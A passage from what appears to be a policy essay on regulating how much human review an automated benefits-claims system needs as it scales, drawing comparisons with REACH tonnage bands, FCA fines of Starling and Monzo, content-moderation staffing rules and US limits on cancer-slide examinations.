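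The tonnage bands apply again at each tenfold increase, unlike the user thresholds in China and the EU. The bands also tie the evidence required to the volume. The benefits agency's approval has no such link, even though a higher volume calls for a larger test. A similar law for AI could require a larger test at each step and let the developer decide whether growth is worth the cost.

Tonnage is a rough measure of how much of a substance reaches people, just as claims per day is a rough measure of harm. Half a tonne of a potent poison can do more damage than a thousand tonnes of a mild substance, so REACH separately allows dangerous substances to be restricted or banned at any tonnage. The tonnage bands also apply to each company separately, so ten importers bringing in 0.9 tonnes each stay below the first threshold, although together they import nine tonnes. Ten agencies that bought the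 same claims system could escape a volume rule in the same way.

### Banks that outgrew their controls

British financial regulation relies on a general duty rather than setting a number of customers at which a bank must reassess its controls. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has fined two app-based banks whose controls did not keep up with their growth. One of them, Starling, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In 2024 the FCA fined it £29 million for failings in its controls against financial crime. Starling had discovered in January 2023 that, since 2017, its automated screening had checked customers against only a fraction of the full list of people under financial sanctions, so the same error affected every customer screened.

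Monzo grew from about 600,000 customers in 2018 to over 5.8 million in 2022. The FCA fined it £21.1 million in July 2025 after finding that its controls had not kept pace with this growth. The bank had accepted customers who gave obviously implausible addresses, including Buckingham Palace.

Both banks had breached the principle that a firm must control its affairs responsibly and have "adequate risk management systems". A duty like this fits any business and any rate of growth, and a firm can't avoid it by staying just below a numerical threshold. But the firm must judge for itself when its controls have become inadequate, and the penalty comes late. Monzo was fined about five years after the main period of weak controls ended.

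The FCA had also intervened earlier. It restricted Monzo from August 2020, and Starling from September 2021, from opening accounts for new high-risk customers while they improved their controls. Both banks breached the restrictions. Monzo signed up more than 34,000 high-risk customers, and Starling opened more than 54,000 accounts for 49,000 such customers. A volume cap evidently needs its own monitoring, particularly when the capped organisation's controls have already failed.

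### Does any rule use review capacity as its trigger?

None of these AI laws and policies requires a reassessment when reviewers have too much work, and none mentions utilisation, the length of a review queue or the minutes available for each case. The FCA's restrictions on the two banks come closest, because they tied growth to the state of the banks' controls, but each was an order to one firm and was not specifically about AI review.

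Several rules regulate the staff who review content. China's measures require companion services to have content management staff in proportion to the type and scale of the service and the characteristics of its users, according to Latham & Watkins. A provider that doubles its users without hiring anyone may breach this duty, but the breach does not trigger a new assessment. Under the Digital Services Act, a designated service may have to add content moderation resources to address the risks it finds. Very large platforms must also publish how many people they assign to moderation, by language. This reporting duty applies only to platforms, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not make it subject to the duty.

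This finding covers only a few jurisdictions and mostly rules that apply across industries. Rules for particular industries, licence conditions and contracts may well refer to capacity, and regulators could interpret general terms such as "necessary support" or "change of the risk" to include it. The technical standards that will supply the details of the AI Act could also address it.

Lawmakers can regulate review capacity directly, as a US rule on medical laboratories does. Federal regulations let a person examine at most 100 slides for signs of cancer in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which allows just under five minutes per slide. A supervisor sets each examiner's limit, which may be lower, and must reassess it at least every six months. Under the regulation, the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". At the benefits agency, a comparable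 limit would be 30 claims per reviewer a day. Ten reviewers could then decide 300 referrals, and above 3,000 claims a day the agency would have to hire more reviewers, let claims wait or send fewer to the system.

Lawmakers have a practical reason to prefer user numbers to review capacity. A regulator can compare a user count with app-store data or network traffic, but review capacity depends on how long a proper review takes, which the deployer knows best. An agency could halve its official review time and then report that its reviewers had ample spare capacity. Laboratory regulators avoid this by setting the limit themselves. This is easier for slides than for benefit claims, which can involve anything from a missing signature to years of irregular income. For varied cases, a law could instead require the deployer to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, and to measure it again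 before letting them work faster.
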